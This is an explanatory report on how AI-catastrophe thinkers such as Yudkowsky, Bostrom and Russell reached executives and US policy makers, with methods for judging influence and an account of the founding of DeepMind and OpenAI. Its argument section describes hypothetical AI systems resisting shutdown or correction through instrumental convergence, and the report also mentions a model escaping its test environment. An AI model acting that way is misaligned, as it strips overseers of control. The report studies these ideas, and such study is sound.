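# How thinkers who warn of AI catastrophe have influenced technology executives and US national policy makers

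## Who the thinkers are, what they argue and how they reach power

Since about 2000, a small group of writers and researchers has warned that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could kill everyone or permanently take control of the future away from humans. The idea is older. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023) traces it to Alan Turing, and in 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good described a machine that could redesign itself to become ever more intelligent. After 2000, some people made the warning their career. They founded institutes, raised money and found listeners among AI developers and US policy makers. In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the leading AI companies, both called for slower AI development.

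An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. A catastrophic risk is a risk of mass death or comparable damage. This second term is broader, and most US bills on the subject use it. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) found both believers and critics using "catastrophic" and "existential" as if they meant the same thing. Superintelligence means an AI system far more capable than the best humans at nearly all mental work, and alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue the goals its makers intend.

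### The people

The thinkers fall roughly into three groups. The core group expects catastrophe by default. Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit, and Nate Soares is its president. In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that if any group builds superintelligence with anything like current techniques, all humans will die. They want an international treaty that would shut down research leading to superintelligence. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, recalls that in 2022 Yudkowsky announced, ostensibly as an April Fool's joke, that survival was unattainable and that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity". Even critics acknowledge Yudkowsky's importance. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain that no single text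 unites the AI safety community, but they call Yudkowsky its central figure and the book the nearest thing to a canonical case.

Several academics also think the risk is serious but do not share that certainty. The philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014, the physicist Max Tegmark published *Life 3.0* in 2017, and Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, published *Human Compatible* in 2019. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio joined later and brought more scientific standing than anyone before them. They had shared a Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for work on the neural networks behind modern AI. Hinton left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the dangers, and has since won a Nobel Prize.

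The outer ring consists of company leaders who voice the same fear while building AI. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind (now part of Google), gave odds of extinction as early as 2011. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk have all said that AI could end very badly. *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Altman and Musk quickly agreed when Amodei asked for a slowdown in September 2026. The venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya answered that Amodei was making a case for concentrating power in Anthropic. All the company heads' warnings attract this suspicion, which is hard to dismiss because rules strict enough to stop a dangerous model may also keep out a smaller rival.

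The press and political opponents call many of these people "doomers", a word few of them like. TechTarget describes it as more often an insult than a self-description, and Qureshi, summarising a podcast interview about Silicon Valley's culture, reports that it has become the lowest-status label there. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that super PACs (political spending groups) backed by Meta, OpenAI and technology figures allied with President Trump have used it against the whole AI safety community. *Some reasons to not say doomer* objects that the label turns a belief, which evidence can change, into an identity and then into a tribe. Amodei uses "doomerism" for a quasi-religious way of thinking about AI, which he tells readers to avoid. Below, "doomer" means only a person who thinks advanced AI has a substantial chance of causing human extinction or permanent loss of control.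 That definition fits people in all three rings, including some who reject the label.

### The argument

AI could contribute to mass death in two broad ways. People might use it to make weapons, or they might lose control of it. Most US officials find the weapons danger easier to picture. The doomers' distinctive argument is about loss of control. It has several steps, and a person can accept or reject each one separately.

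The argument starts from the claim that machine ability need not stop at the human level. MIRI's *The Problem* cites AlphaGo Zero, a program that in three days went from no knowledge of Go to playing better than any human. Transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire, and adding computing power to an AI is far easier than enlarging a brain. An AI that is good at AI research could also help build a better one, which would build a better one still, in what Good called an "intelligence explosion". The argument does not strictly need such an explosion, but one would leave people much less time to react.

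These thinkers also argue that the goals of such a system may not match ours. Engineers do not write a modern AI's behaviour line by line. They run a training process that adjusts billions of numbers until the outputs look right, and nobody can tell from those numbers what goals the system has. The makers may specify a goal badly, as King Midas did when he wished for everything he touched to turn to gold. Or the training may instil a different goal that was merely correlated with good results in training. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this second failure to evolution, which selected humans for having descendants but produced creatures with a taste for ice cream.

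These thinkers argue that people can't count on correcting a capable system after noticing a mistake, because almost any goal gives the system a reason to prevent correction. It can't reach its goal if someone shuts it down or replaces that goal, and more resources help with nearly everything. Bostrom used the term "instrumental convergence" for the idea that very different final goals lead to the same intermediate ones. The idea doesn't depend on the system having feelings or a will to live. A chess program defends its queen because doing so helps it win, and saying that it "wants" to win is shorthand. If the system is also much better than people at planning, persuasion and science, its makers would probably fail to correct it.

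The last step in the argument is to explain why anyone would build and deploy such a system, which Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini treat as a separate question in their review of the philosophical literature. The usual answer is competition. In February 2026 Russell said he believed the chief executive of each main AI company wants to "disarm" but cannot do so alone, because competitors would overtake the company and investors would remove its chief, as Bove (2026) reported in *Big Tech execs playing ‘Russian roulette’ in the AI arms race*. Amodei had made a similar point about countries a month earlier in *The Adolescence of Technology*, calling even a substantial slowdown "fundamentally untenable" because authoritarian states would carry on if democracies stopped. Eight months later he called for one anyway, along with an attempt to coordinate with those states.

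### How likely they think it is

People in the field use "p(doom)" to mean a personal estimate of the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. The estimates below come from *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, except for Amodei's and Evan Hubinger's, which Axios reported in *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026).

| Speaker | Date | Estimate |
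|---|---|---|
| Shane Legg, co-founder of DeepMind | 2011 | "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%" for extinction within a year of roughly human-level AI |
| Yoshua Bengio | 2023 | About 20% for a catastrophic outcome |
| Paul Christiano, former head of alignment at OpenAI | 2023 | 20% that most humans die within ten years of AI that makes human labour obsolete; 46% that humanity has irreversibly spoiled its future by then |
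| Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety | 2023 | Above 80%, up from about 20% two years before |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 2024 | More than 50% |
| Dario Amodei | 2025 | 25% that things go "really, really badly" |
| Evan Hubinger, head of alignment science at Anthropic | September 2026 | More than 10% for extinction within ten years |

MIRI's leadership goes higher, to upward of 90% if governments do not step in aggressively and soon.

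These numbers deserve little weight as measurements, because they concern different events over different periods, and a list compiled by advocates will lean towards alarm. Hinton's own figure depends on the setting, because he has also said that he would give a 10% chance of extinction within 20 years if he were advising governments. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) quotes him telling CNN that anybody who offers such a probability is making a wild guess. Yudkowsky and Soares also dislike these estimates, because a single number hides whether the speaker thinks the world cannot prevent disaster or could but will not. The two views have opposite implications for a legislator, since laws could help only in the second case. The figures do show that prominent builders of AI say they take the danger seriously.

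### Why sceptics reject it

Sceptics usually dispute the middle of the argument. The psychologist Steven Pinker objected in *Enlightenment Now* (2018) that it confuses intelligence with a drive to dominate, and he still disputed the doomers' forecasts in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026). The doomers reply that instrumental convergence needs no such drive, so the dispute is about whether trained systems will pursue long-range goals that single-mindedly. Kraus doubts that anyone can know yet. Kraus argues that evolution had no engineer who could stop the process, test the result and change course, whereas AI companies do this all the time and may be able to use today's systems to help align the next ones. Even a misaligned system might fail to seize power against billions of people and other AIs set to watch it. Visible accidents could also provoke governments to act before superintelligence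 arrives. The outcry of September 2026 somewhat supports this last point, at least in showing that alarm can come before then.

Some critics object to the effects of these warnings, whether or not the warnings are true. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, argues that talk of apocalypse draws attention away from data centres and AI weapons while executives get rich. Others say such talk caused the boom in AI investment. Swoboda and colleagues, one of whom works for an institute that campaigns on AI risk, looked for evidence of this and found none. The success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the investment.

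### Organisations and money

Four organisations come up again and again in the cases that follow:

- MIRI, which began in 2000 under another name, spent two decades on the technical problem of alignment and now campaigns to stop superintelligence.
- The Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark and others founded in 2014, organises open letters, makes grants and lobbies governments.
- The Center for AI Safety, in San Francisco, issued the one-sentence statement of 2023 that ranked extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority.
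- Open Philanthropy, which took the name Coefficient Giving in 2025, gives away chiefly the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, and has been the largest charitable funder of work on AI risk.

Much of the money and many of the staff come from effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find and fund the most effective ways of doing good. Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, dates it to 2009, when the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least a tenth of their income to effective charities. Early on, the movement focused on which charity saves the most lives per dollar. Some of its donors and graduates then turned to AI, because even a small cut in the chance of extinction can outweigh almost anything else if future generations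 count too. By 2026 EA was prominent enough for Trump administration officials to denounce it by name.

### Five channels

Ideas about AI catastrophe have reached decision makers by five channels: writings, personal contact, money, staff and public pressure.

Writing is the oldest way these thinkers have reached people in power. It can influence readers the author never meets, without an introduction and even years later. Bostrom and Yudkowsky wrote for anyone interested. Company heads now write directly for officials, as Amodei did in an essay urging policymakers to prepare for "serious AI autonomy risks".

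Personal contact matters more here than in most fields because so few people can build the most capable systems, and persuading one founder may have more effect than persuading a large readership. Such contact is also hard to document. In The Jakarta Post's *AI arms race risks human extinction, warns top computing expert* (2026), Russell says that some chief executives have told him privately that they wish to disarm, but nobody outside those conversations can check this. His dealings with Congress are better documented. The records include the *Written Statement of Stuart Russell* (2023), submitted for a Senate forum whose title included the words "Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios".

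Money mostly supports the other channels of influence, paying researchers, policy fellows and, lately, video makers. The Philadelphia Inquirer found that the Future of Life Institute had funded 30 media projects by April 2026 and planned to spend $100,000 a month on them.

Staff carry their beliefs into the institutions that hire them. Forlini describes EA adherents taking jobs at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind because they wanted to make AI safe. Christiano led alignment work at OpenAI, became head of safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute, and joined OpenAI's board in September 2026. Employees who are hard to replace can also threaten to leave. In 2018 about 3,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a military AI contract, and within months the company said it would not renew the contract. *Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020) attributes such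 successes partly to the short supply of AI talent. Employees who fear extinction from AI have the same leverage, although the Maven protest was not about that risk.

Public pressure was the last of these channels to develop. In September 2026 a resignation post by the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon drew more than 110 million views, and the alarm soon reached senators. A message that reaches executives or policy makers through one of these channels may not change their decisions, and proving that it did requires separate methods.

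### Experts whom officials consult

Political scientists use the term epistemic community for a network of recognised experts whom officials consult on questions too uncertain or too technical to settle themselves. The members share beliefs about what causes what, standards of evidence and a policy they want adopted. Nuclear scientists and strategists formed one before the 1972 treaty that limited American and Soviet missile defences. Belfield takes from the political scientist Mai'a Cross five conditions under which such a community is more likely to persuade:

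1. The issue is uncertain and people care about it.
2. The experts have access to decision makers and understand them.
3. The field has what Cross calls coherence: respected numbers, a technical subject, and aims compatible with the norms of existing institutions.
4. The experts step in early, or while the matter is still in the hands of technical officials.
5. They are credible, and more united and certain than their competitors.

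Belfield judged in 2020 that all five favoured the AI community, but warned that its opportunity might shrink as the subject became political. But this community was broad, and included campaigners against autonomous weapons and researchers on biased algorithms as well as people worried about extinction. Belfield, who worked at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, belonged to it.

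The conditions look less favourable for the doomers alone. They have uncertainty, public attention and access, but their quantitative evidence is weak. Belfield could cite measured error rates in AI systems, but nobody can measure the frequency of human extinction, and a p(doom) is no substitute. Tests of whether a model can help make a weapon give officials firmer evidence, which may be one reason US bills refer to catastrophic risk. Experts also disagree about the risk. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, thinks doom is much less likely than nuclear holocaust. Researchers in "AI ethics" also want regulation, but many of them regard talk of human-level AI as a distraction from present harms, as *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* notes.

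The doomers also disagree about tactics. *Book Review*, an essay on Yudkowsky and Soares's book from the blog *Astral Codex Ten*, contrasts incrementalists with MIRI. Incrementalists keep a moderate tone so that officials and companies will keep talking to them, while MIRI thinks the public is tired of careful phrasing and might rise up against AI if somebody stated the case bluntly. If Cross is right about timing, the moderate approach should work best while few people are paying attention and become somewhat less effective once the parties have taken sides.

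## How to tell whether advocacy changed a decision

Both incrementalists and MIRI can point to laws, company policies and speeches that resemble what they asked for, but the resemblance doesn't show that their advocacy had any effect. Advocacy influenced a decision to the extent that the decision would have been different without it. *Lobbying Influence* (Oeri, Rinscheid and Kachi, 2021) traces this idea to the political scientist Robert Dahl, who defined A's power over B as the extent to which A can get B to do something "that B would not otherwise do".

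Nobody can observe the counterfactual, which is what would have happened without the advocacy. Advocacy may change only the timing or details of a decision, for example by getting a bill passed a year earlier or with a heavier fine. An advocate who loses may still have prevented something worse. Andreas Dür's *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU* (2008) describes influence as the ability to shape a decision in line with one's own preferences. That is too narrow for AI, because warning that a technology is very powerful can also make people want to build it. Below, influence means any difference the advocacy made, including differences the advocates regret.

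People often mistake access for influence. A researcher who testifies to a Senate committee or dines with a chief executive may not persuade anyone. Agreement is also weak evidence, because the executive may already have had the same fear. The people involved also have motives to claim or deny influence. Advocacy groups want to satisfy their donors, while politicians, in a phrase Dür quotes from an older survey of the field, make "equally vociferous claims of freedom from any outside influence". AI executives, by contrast, may want to credit a safety thinker because it makes them look responsible.

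### Beliefs, words, decisions and conduct

An argument can change what people believe, what they say, what they formally decide or what they then do, and any of these can change without the others. What Amodei said publicly changed in 2026, when he began to speak in favor of a slowdown. His beliefs may have changed too, or he may have held the same view all along and judged that it had become safe to voice. A binding commitment by Anthropic to slow down would be a formal decision. If Anthropic then trained its next model later than it could have, its actions would have changed too.

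Most research examines only formal decisions because they are the easiest to document. *Measuring lobbying success spatially* (Bernhagen, Dür and Marshall, 2014) does the same, leaving out a policy's effects on society once officials carry it out. But a decision and its later effects can differ widely. When Google gave way to the staff protest over Project Maven in June 2018, it also published a set of AI principles. Belfield recounts that in August, news emerged of a secret Google project to build a censored search engine for China. Two employees wrote that organising against one project after another "cannot be our only safeguard against unethical decisions". The protest may have changed Google's decision about one contract without changing much of its conduct elsewhere.

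### Three ways to measure influence

Dür's review covers the three methods that political scientists have mostly used on lobbying: process tracing, attributed influence and preference attainment.

Process tracing tests a causal claim about one case by looking for the evidence that each step in the supposed causal chain should have left. A researcher studying a lobby group looks at what it wanted, whom it reached, how those people responded, how closely the outcome matched its wishes and whether it was pleased afterwards. Maria Green Cowles used the method to argue that a club of large companies, the European Round Table of Industrialists, helped bring about the Single European Act of the 1980s. Her evidence was the club's access to leaders, the reappearance of its ideas in their decisions and the timing. Such evidence alone can't rule out that governments already wanted the treaty and welcomed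 industrialists who agreed with them.

The method often misses influence because private persuasion leaves gaps in the record, and a strict researcher may treat a gap as proof that nothing happened. Interviews fill some gaps, but people forget, and they make a tidy story out of what they remember. Visible effort is also a poor guide to influence. European officials may soften a farm reform because they expect farmers to object, in which case the farm lobby has affected the reform without doing anything. Nor can a handful of traced cases show how often advocacy works. Episodes of AI advocacy became well known because something happened, so they can't show how often advocates tried and failed.

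The second method, attributed influence, is simpler. Researchers ask the groups themselves, their peers or outside experts who was influential. The answers can cover every channel, including private ones, but they measure perceptions of influence. Dür found that non-governmental organisations and business lobbyists each complained of having little influence over European trade policy compared with the other. Experts may just repeat a reputation they have read about. Rivals may exaggerate a group's power to provoke a backlash against it, and that may be happening when a politician says that effective altruists have captured a government. Effective altruists also have a reason to exaggerate their influence, because doing so could help them raise money.

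Preference attainment measures influence by how close an outcome is to what an advocate asked for. Researchers can apply it to hundreds of decisions without access to private conversations. *Interest group success in the European Union* (Dür, Bernhagen and Marshall, 2015) used the positions of more than a thousand organisations and found that business was less successful overall than citizen groups. But a group can get everything it wanted without having done anything, so researchers often call the result "success" and keep "influence" for cases where they can show that the group caused the outcome.

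Simple closeness also treats radicals unfairly. Suppose that AI policy runs from 0 (no rules) to 10 (a complete ban), and that it moves from 1 to 3. A moderate group that wanted 4 ends up one point from its goal, and a group that wanted a ban ends up seven points away. By closeness the moderates won easily. Yet the policy moved two points towards each group's goal, and the radicals may have done all the pushing. A better measure subtracts the final distance from the starting distance, which gives both groups a gain of 2:

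gain = |goal − starting point| − |goal − outcome|

Which groups appear to have succeeded depends heavily on the starting point used for comparison. Bernhagen and colleagues tried measures with and without a "reversion point", the policy that applies if lawmakers agree on nothing, and got different assessments of who had succeeded. The reversion point is still not quite the policy that lawmakers would have adopted without lobbying. If they would have adopted the same policy anyway, the groups had no influence, even if that policy is far from the reversion point.

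Oeri and colleagues compared the methods. They surveyed 312 organisations involved in Swiss energy policy, asked each how influential it was and which others were influential, and checked the organisations' stated wishes against what parliament adopted on 44 questions. Outcomes matched wishes 61% of the time, but more than half of the organisations did not appear on any respondent's list of influential ones. Organisations with bigger political budgets had stronger reputations but were slightly less likely to get what they wanted. Reputation and success in getting what they wanted showed no common trend. A study that measured only reputation and one that measured only outcomes could therefore have reached opposite conclusions about money.

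Dür advises combining methods, because process tracing tends to understate influence and preference attainment tends to overstate it. He admits that he has no rule for cases where the methods disagree. Animal Ask, an organisation that studies which campaigns animal advocates should run, is more pessimistic. It reviewed 16 studies that estimated how often lobbying succeeds. In the 14 observational studies, the rates clustered around 50%, perhaps because most disputes have a winner and a loser. Only one of the 16, a field experiment, could separate the effect of lobbying from what would have happened anyway. Experiments, polls and spending data can help with questions about many legislators or voters. For a single decision by a few people, process tracing remains the best method, provided that the researcher tests rival explanations as rigorously as the favoured one.

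### Four tests for a causal story

*Understanding Process Tracing* (Collier, 2011) sorts evidence into four tests, according to whether passing is necessary for accepting a claim, sufficient for it, both or neither. The table gives invented examples for the claim that a senator introduced an AI bill because of a particular book.

| Test | If the claim passes | If it fails | Invented example |
|---|---|---|---|
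| Straw in the wind | Slightly more plausible | Slightly less plausible | The senator and the author attended the same conference |
| Hoop | Still possible | Eliminated | The senator or an aide knew the book's argument before deciding on a bill |
| Smoking gun | Confirmed | Somewhat weaker | A memo from the time tells staff to draft the bill because of the book |
| Doubly decisive | Confirmed, and its rivals eliminated | Eliminated | A complete record of the senator's deliberations gives the book as the only reason for the bill |

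Hoop tests are often the easiest to run, because many need only dates. If the senator's office had decided on the bill before anyone there came across the book or its argument, the book did not cause that decision.

The same piece of evidence can fall into different categories, depending on how unusual it is. Collier illustrates this with the Sherlock Holmes story "Silver Blaze", in which a racehorse trainer dies with a surgical knife on him. If the knife is extraordinary, it is a smoking gun showing that he meant to injure the horse. If it is merely unusual, it is a straw in the wind. Similarly, how much an executive's praise for an author proves depends on how freely that executive praises people.

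Evidence that confirms one explanation and rules out the others is rare in social science, but several weaker tests can together do the same. In "Silver Blaze", Sherlock Holmes rules out two suspects because they fail hoop tests, which an explanation must pass to remain plausible. Lesser clues then suggest that the horse kicked its trainer to death. This method works only if the list of suspects is complete.

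### Bayes' rule and a worked example

Fairfield and Charman (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian analysis for process tracing*, consider the four categories unnecessary, because evidence supports a claim to a greater or lesser degree. They use Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a hypothesis H after a piece of evidence E:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / [P(E | H) × P(H) + P(E | not H) × P(not H)]

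Here P(H) is the prior, the probability of the hypothesis before the evidence. P(E | H) is the probability of finding the evidence if the hypothesis is true, and P(E | not H) is the probability of finding it if the hypothesis is false. The ratio of the last two, called the likelihood ratio, determines how much the evidence should shift the odds that the hypothesis is true. Evidence that is equally likely either way shouldn't shift them, however dramatic it is.

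The following numbers are illustrative and describe no real case. A researcher starts with a probability of 0.3 that an author's writings changed an executive's decision. Then a private email from the time comes to light in which the executive credits the author. The researcher thinks such an email would exist with probability 0.6 if there was influence and 0.1 if there was not. The new probability is:

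(0.6 × 0.3) / (0.6 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7) = 0.18 / 0.25 = 0.72

Suppose that instead of the email the researcher has only an advocacy group's statement claiming credit for the decision. The group would very probably say so if it had been influential (0.9), but it would probably say so anyway (0.7):

(0.9 × 0.3) / (0.9 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7) = 0.27 / 0.76 ≈ 0.36

The email has a likelihood ratio of 6 and the group's claim has one of about 1.3, so the claim barely changes the estimate. If ten allied groups made the same claim and the researcher treated each as independent, the probability would rise to 0.84, which is higher than it was after the email. But if the groups copied one another, their ten claims would provide little more evidence than one.

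The lack of an email is evidence against influence only if someone has been able to look for one. If a researcher read all the executive's correspondence and found no such email, the probability that advocacy changed the decision would fall from 0.3 to 0.16, but it should stay at 0.3 if the correspondence is closed.

The 0.1 is the least reliable number in the example because "no influence" covers many different explanations, which is why Fairfield and Charman recommend comparing a hypothesis with specific rivals. An executive who acted purely for profit might well have only a 0.1 chance of privately crediting an author. But an executive who already believed in the danger and enjoyed finding a writer who agreed might have a 0.5 chance. If that were the only serious rival explanation, the same email would raise the probability of influence from 0.3 to only 0.34.

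Nobody knows such probabilities precisely, and Fairfield and Charman warn that putting numbers on them involves a good deal of arbitrary judgment. They suggest that researchers can start from equal priors, or publish only the likelihood ratios and let readers supply their own priors. In *A Seminal Achievement*, Bennett (2022) repeats a colleague's argument that the method exposes judgments researchers had to make anyway. That seems right for AI advocacy, where exact numbers matter much less than asking how likely the same evidence would be if the advocates had made no difference.

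### Rival explanations

Five rivals deserve a test in every case: commercial interest, national security, visible incidents, public opinion and prior conviction.

Commercial interest can produce decisions that look like caution. A company may publish safety rules to reassure customers, or support regulation that a smaller competitor can't afford to follow. A lack of lobbying doesn't rule out commercial influence. *Structural lobbying power?* (2026) reports a survey of interest group leaders in eight European polities during the Covid-19 pandemic. Leaders of larger organisations said they got more of what they wanted, even when they lobbied little. This result relies on the leaders' own perceptions, but it fits the older idea that governments look after important industries without being asked.

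Officials may want to control AI for national security reasons that have nothing to do with extinction, such as fear of a rival state's army or of terrorists with better instructions for making a weapon. A measure's content can help show which concern motivated it. A rule that denies a technology to one country but lets domestic companies build anything they like is poorly designed to prevent loss of control, even if its sponsors have read warnings about that risk.

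A visible incident, such as a cyberattack or a model that escapes its test environment, may alarm people who have never heard of the doomers. Timing offers a partial test, since the incident can't explain steps taken before it. When officials act because of an incident, they may still adopt a proposal that advocates supplied, in which case the advocacy shaped their response even though it didn't prompt it.

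Dür warns that researchers may overestimate a group's influence when the public already backs its position. A research synthesis, *Why Do Lobbying, Protest, and Other Forms of Advocacy Often Fail*, concludes that estimates of impact probably depend on whether studies consider public opinion and advocacy together. But advocates also try to change public opinion, and if they succeed, its effect on a decision is part of their influence rather than a competing explanation.

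Prior conviction is probably the hardest alternative explanation to rule out. People who already fear AI seek out authors who share that fear, hire their students and fund their institutes, leaving a record of meetings, praise and money that can look like persuasion. Advocates also pick receptive listeners, and Animal Ask lists groups' tendency to lobby where they expect to win among the main obstacles to measuring the effects of lobbying. The best evidence is what the person said and did before the first contact. Since an early book may have convinced them before they met any advocates, a researcher has to look back further than the first meeting.

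Rival explanations can be true together, as the political scientist Sherry Zaks argued and Collier agreed in a 2019 addendum. Fairfield and Charman deal with mixed motives by treating each mix as a separate hypothesis, such as "mostly security", "both about equally" and "mostly advocacy". This is more realistic than simply asking whether advocates caused a decision.

The same questions apply to each of the cases that follow:

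1. What did the advocates ask for, and when?
2. By which channel did their ideas reach the person who decided, and what evidence from the time shows it?
3. Did beliefs, words, a formal decision or conduct change?
4. Which of the five rivals could explain the change, and what evidence counts against them?
5. What would probably have happened without the advocates, and how much later or weaker would it have been?
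6. Did the advocates want the result they got?

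## The founding of DeepMind and OpenAI, 2010 to 2015

DeepMind and OpenAI are the earliest cases of this influence, and the most awkward for those who warn of AI catastrophe. DeepMind, founded in London in 2010, found its first big investor through a conference that Yudkowsky's institute had helped to create. OpenAI began in 2015 as the project of two men who had recently warned publicly that AI might end the human race. Both companies set out to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most mental work, and Yudkowsky now wants governments to stop them.

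### How DeepMind met its first investor

Of DeepMind's three founders, Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, Legg knew the doomers' ideas best. His doctoral thesis, *Machine super intelligence* (Legg, 2008), studies idealised agents that can learn to perform well in a very wide range of environments. It defines intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals across many environments, whatever those goals are. By this measure, a machine could be highly intelligent while pursuing something terrible, which is the combination the doomers fear. The thesis ends by discussing the broader implications of superintelligent machines.

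Legg also argued with Yudkowsky directly, in comments under Yudkowsky's blog posts in 2008. In one, Legg addressed him as "Eli" and questioned his proposal to measure the power of a mind in bits. In another, Legg suggested that a superintelligent machine would have reason to think about God, since hardly anything else could stop it. So the claim that Yudkowsky's ideas had reached Legg before DeepMind existed passes its hoop test. The comments don't show whether Legg got his fear of AI from Yudkowsky. They read like one researcher arguing with another, and Legg had a theory of his own.

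On Halloween 2009 Legg presented his worries in a public talk to about 50 people at Birkbeck College in London (Wood, 2009, *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020's*). Wood thought the last of the 43 slides, which set out a "Halloween Scenario" for the early 2020s, deserved the most attention. Legg met Hassabis, a neuroscientist and former chess prodigy, at a lecture on AI safety, according to TBPN Digest (2026), which summarises an interview with Hassabis's biographer, Sebastian Mallaby.

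Hassabis and Legg went to the United States to look for money. According to MIRI's *Singularity Summit*, the institute had founded a yearly conference of that name in 2006 with the futurist Ray Kurzweil and the investor Peter Thiel, and the conference regularly drew more than 800 people. At the 2010 Summit in San Francisco, Hassabis spoke on combining neuroscience with machine learning as a route to AGI, and Legg spoke on measuring intelligence. Yudkowsky also spoke. The organisers put recordings of all three talks online.

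What happened between the talks is less certain. According to Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine*, as summarized in a *Book Review* from the newsletter Millicosm, Legg introduced Hassabis to Yudkowsky, and Yudkowsky introduced the pair to Thiel. Hassabis has told interviewers that he won Thiel's attention at a party by talking about chess. Both stories can be true, but they rely on what people remembered after DeepMind had become famous.

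Even if Yudkowsky made the introduction, his arguments may not have persuaded Thiel to invest. A different *Book Review* of Mallaby, on the forum LessWrong, reports that Thiel liked the investment partly because it was contrarian, and that his support had stopped by late 2012. Thiel had also helped to start the Summit four years earlier, so nobody had to persuade him that AGI deserved attention. MIRI gave the two researchers a way to meet such an investor, which probably mattered a good deal in 2010, when very few people with money took AGI seriously. The founders might have found Thiel some other way, but it would have been harder.

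Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, was a much clearer case of a wealthy doomer. *Will AI cause the extinction of humans?* (2011), a post on the physics blog Backreaction, describes him telling a conference in Copenhagen that he feared AIs superior to humans would wipe us out. Tallinn has credited Yudkowsky's essays with convincing him. His fund stayed out of DeepMind's first funding round, joined the next two and ended up with about 1% of the company. People sometimes credit him and Thiel with getting DeepMind started, but a forum post called *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel* drew a correction, evidently from Tallinn himself. DeepMind would at least have started without him, but the stake gave someone who feared extinction a reason to be in touch with the founders.

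### The terms of the sale to Google

Google bought DeepMind in January 2014 for a reported £400 million. According to TBPN Digest, the sale had formal safety conditions, which barred weapons applications and required an independent oversight committee for AGI. Reporters wrote about a planned ethics board at the time, so at least that part doesn't depend on Mallaby's later research. Start-ups rarely sell on such terms. The founders' fear of what they were building explains why they asked for them much better than commercial interest does.

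The contract did little to change Google. The company never said who sat on the ethics board, and in 2025 it revised its published principles to drop a pledge not to build AI weapons. The LessWrong reviewer writes that Hassabis's main reason for choosing Google was its credible promise of enough computing power, rather than safety.

Elon Musk, who had already invested in DeepMind, also bid for the company and lost. According to the same reviewer, Musk may have prompted Google's interest by boasting of his investment to Google's co-founder Larry Page. Musk had recognised Hassabis's ability early, but turned against him after the sale. After that, fear of AGI and resentment of the people most likely to build it both gave him reason to want a rival to DeepMind.

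### Bostrom's readers

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out in July 2014. Within weeks Musk recommended it on Twitter and added that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. He had feared AI before the book came out. In June he had told CNBC that he had invested in DeepMind to keep an eye on AI, and he had brought up *The Terminator*. Bostrom may have given him better arguments for what he already believed.

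In January 2015, shortly after attending the Future of Life Institute's conference in Puerto Rico, Musk gave the institute $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial. The institute spent most of the money on 37 research projects, which it announced that July. This is the advocates' clearest success in this history, because they wanted money for safety research and got it from a donor who had attended their conference. Musk was willing to give because of views he already held, but he needed an organization to fund.

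Sam Altman then ran Y Combinator, an investor in start-ups. He too was already interested in AI, and in February 2014 had posted a short essay naming it as the trend that people were probably ignoring. A year later, in a post called "Machine intelligence, part 1", he wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and he called Bostrom's book the best thing he had seen on the subject. In a second post, in March, he asked governments to regulate the technology. At the end he thanked the people who had read his drafts, including Luke Muehlhauser (then MIRI's executive director), Holden Karnofsky (who would later lead Open Philanthropy) and Dario Amodei.

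The two posts are almost conclusive evidence that doomers' arguments reached Altman before he started OpenAI. He wrote them at the time, named the book and thanked the head of the institute. The posts don't establish whether he started OpenAI because of those arguments. He called for regulation in them, and people who want a technology regulated don't usually go on to build it.

### The emails of 2015

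On 25 May 2015 Altman emailed Musk that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought the answer was almost definitely no. He wrote that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first, and asked what Musk thought of a "Manhattan Project for AI". Musk replied that it was probably worth a conversation. Tech Emails, an online archive of such correspondence, lists Altman's message among the documents from *Musk v. Altman*.

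Altman starts from the same fear as the doomers but adds one premise, that nobody can stop AI, and reaches a conclusion that Yudkowsky rejects. Anyone who accepts both the danger and that premise has a respectable reason to start a laboratory.

Exhibits in Field's *All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman* show that on 24 June Altman proposed building "the first general AI" with safety as "a first-class requirement". A foundation would own the technology, and five people would govern it: Altman, Musk, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and Dustin Moskovitz, the main donor behind Open Philanthropy. Altman also mentioned a letter calling for regulation, which he now proposed to release after the laboratory was under way. Musk replied, "Agree on all."

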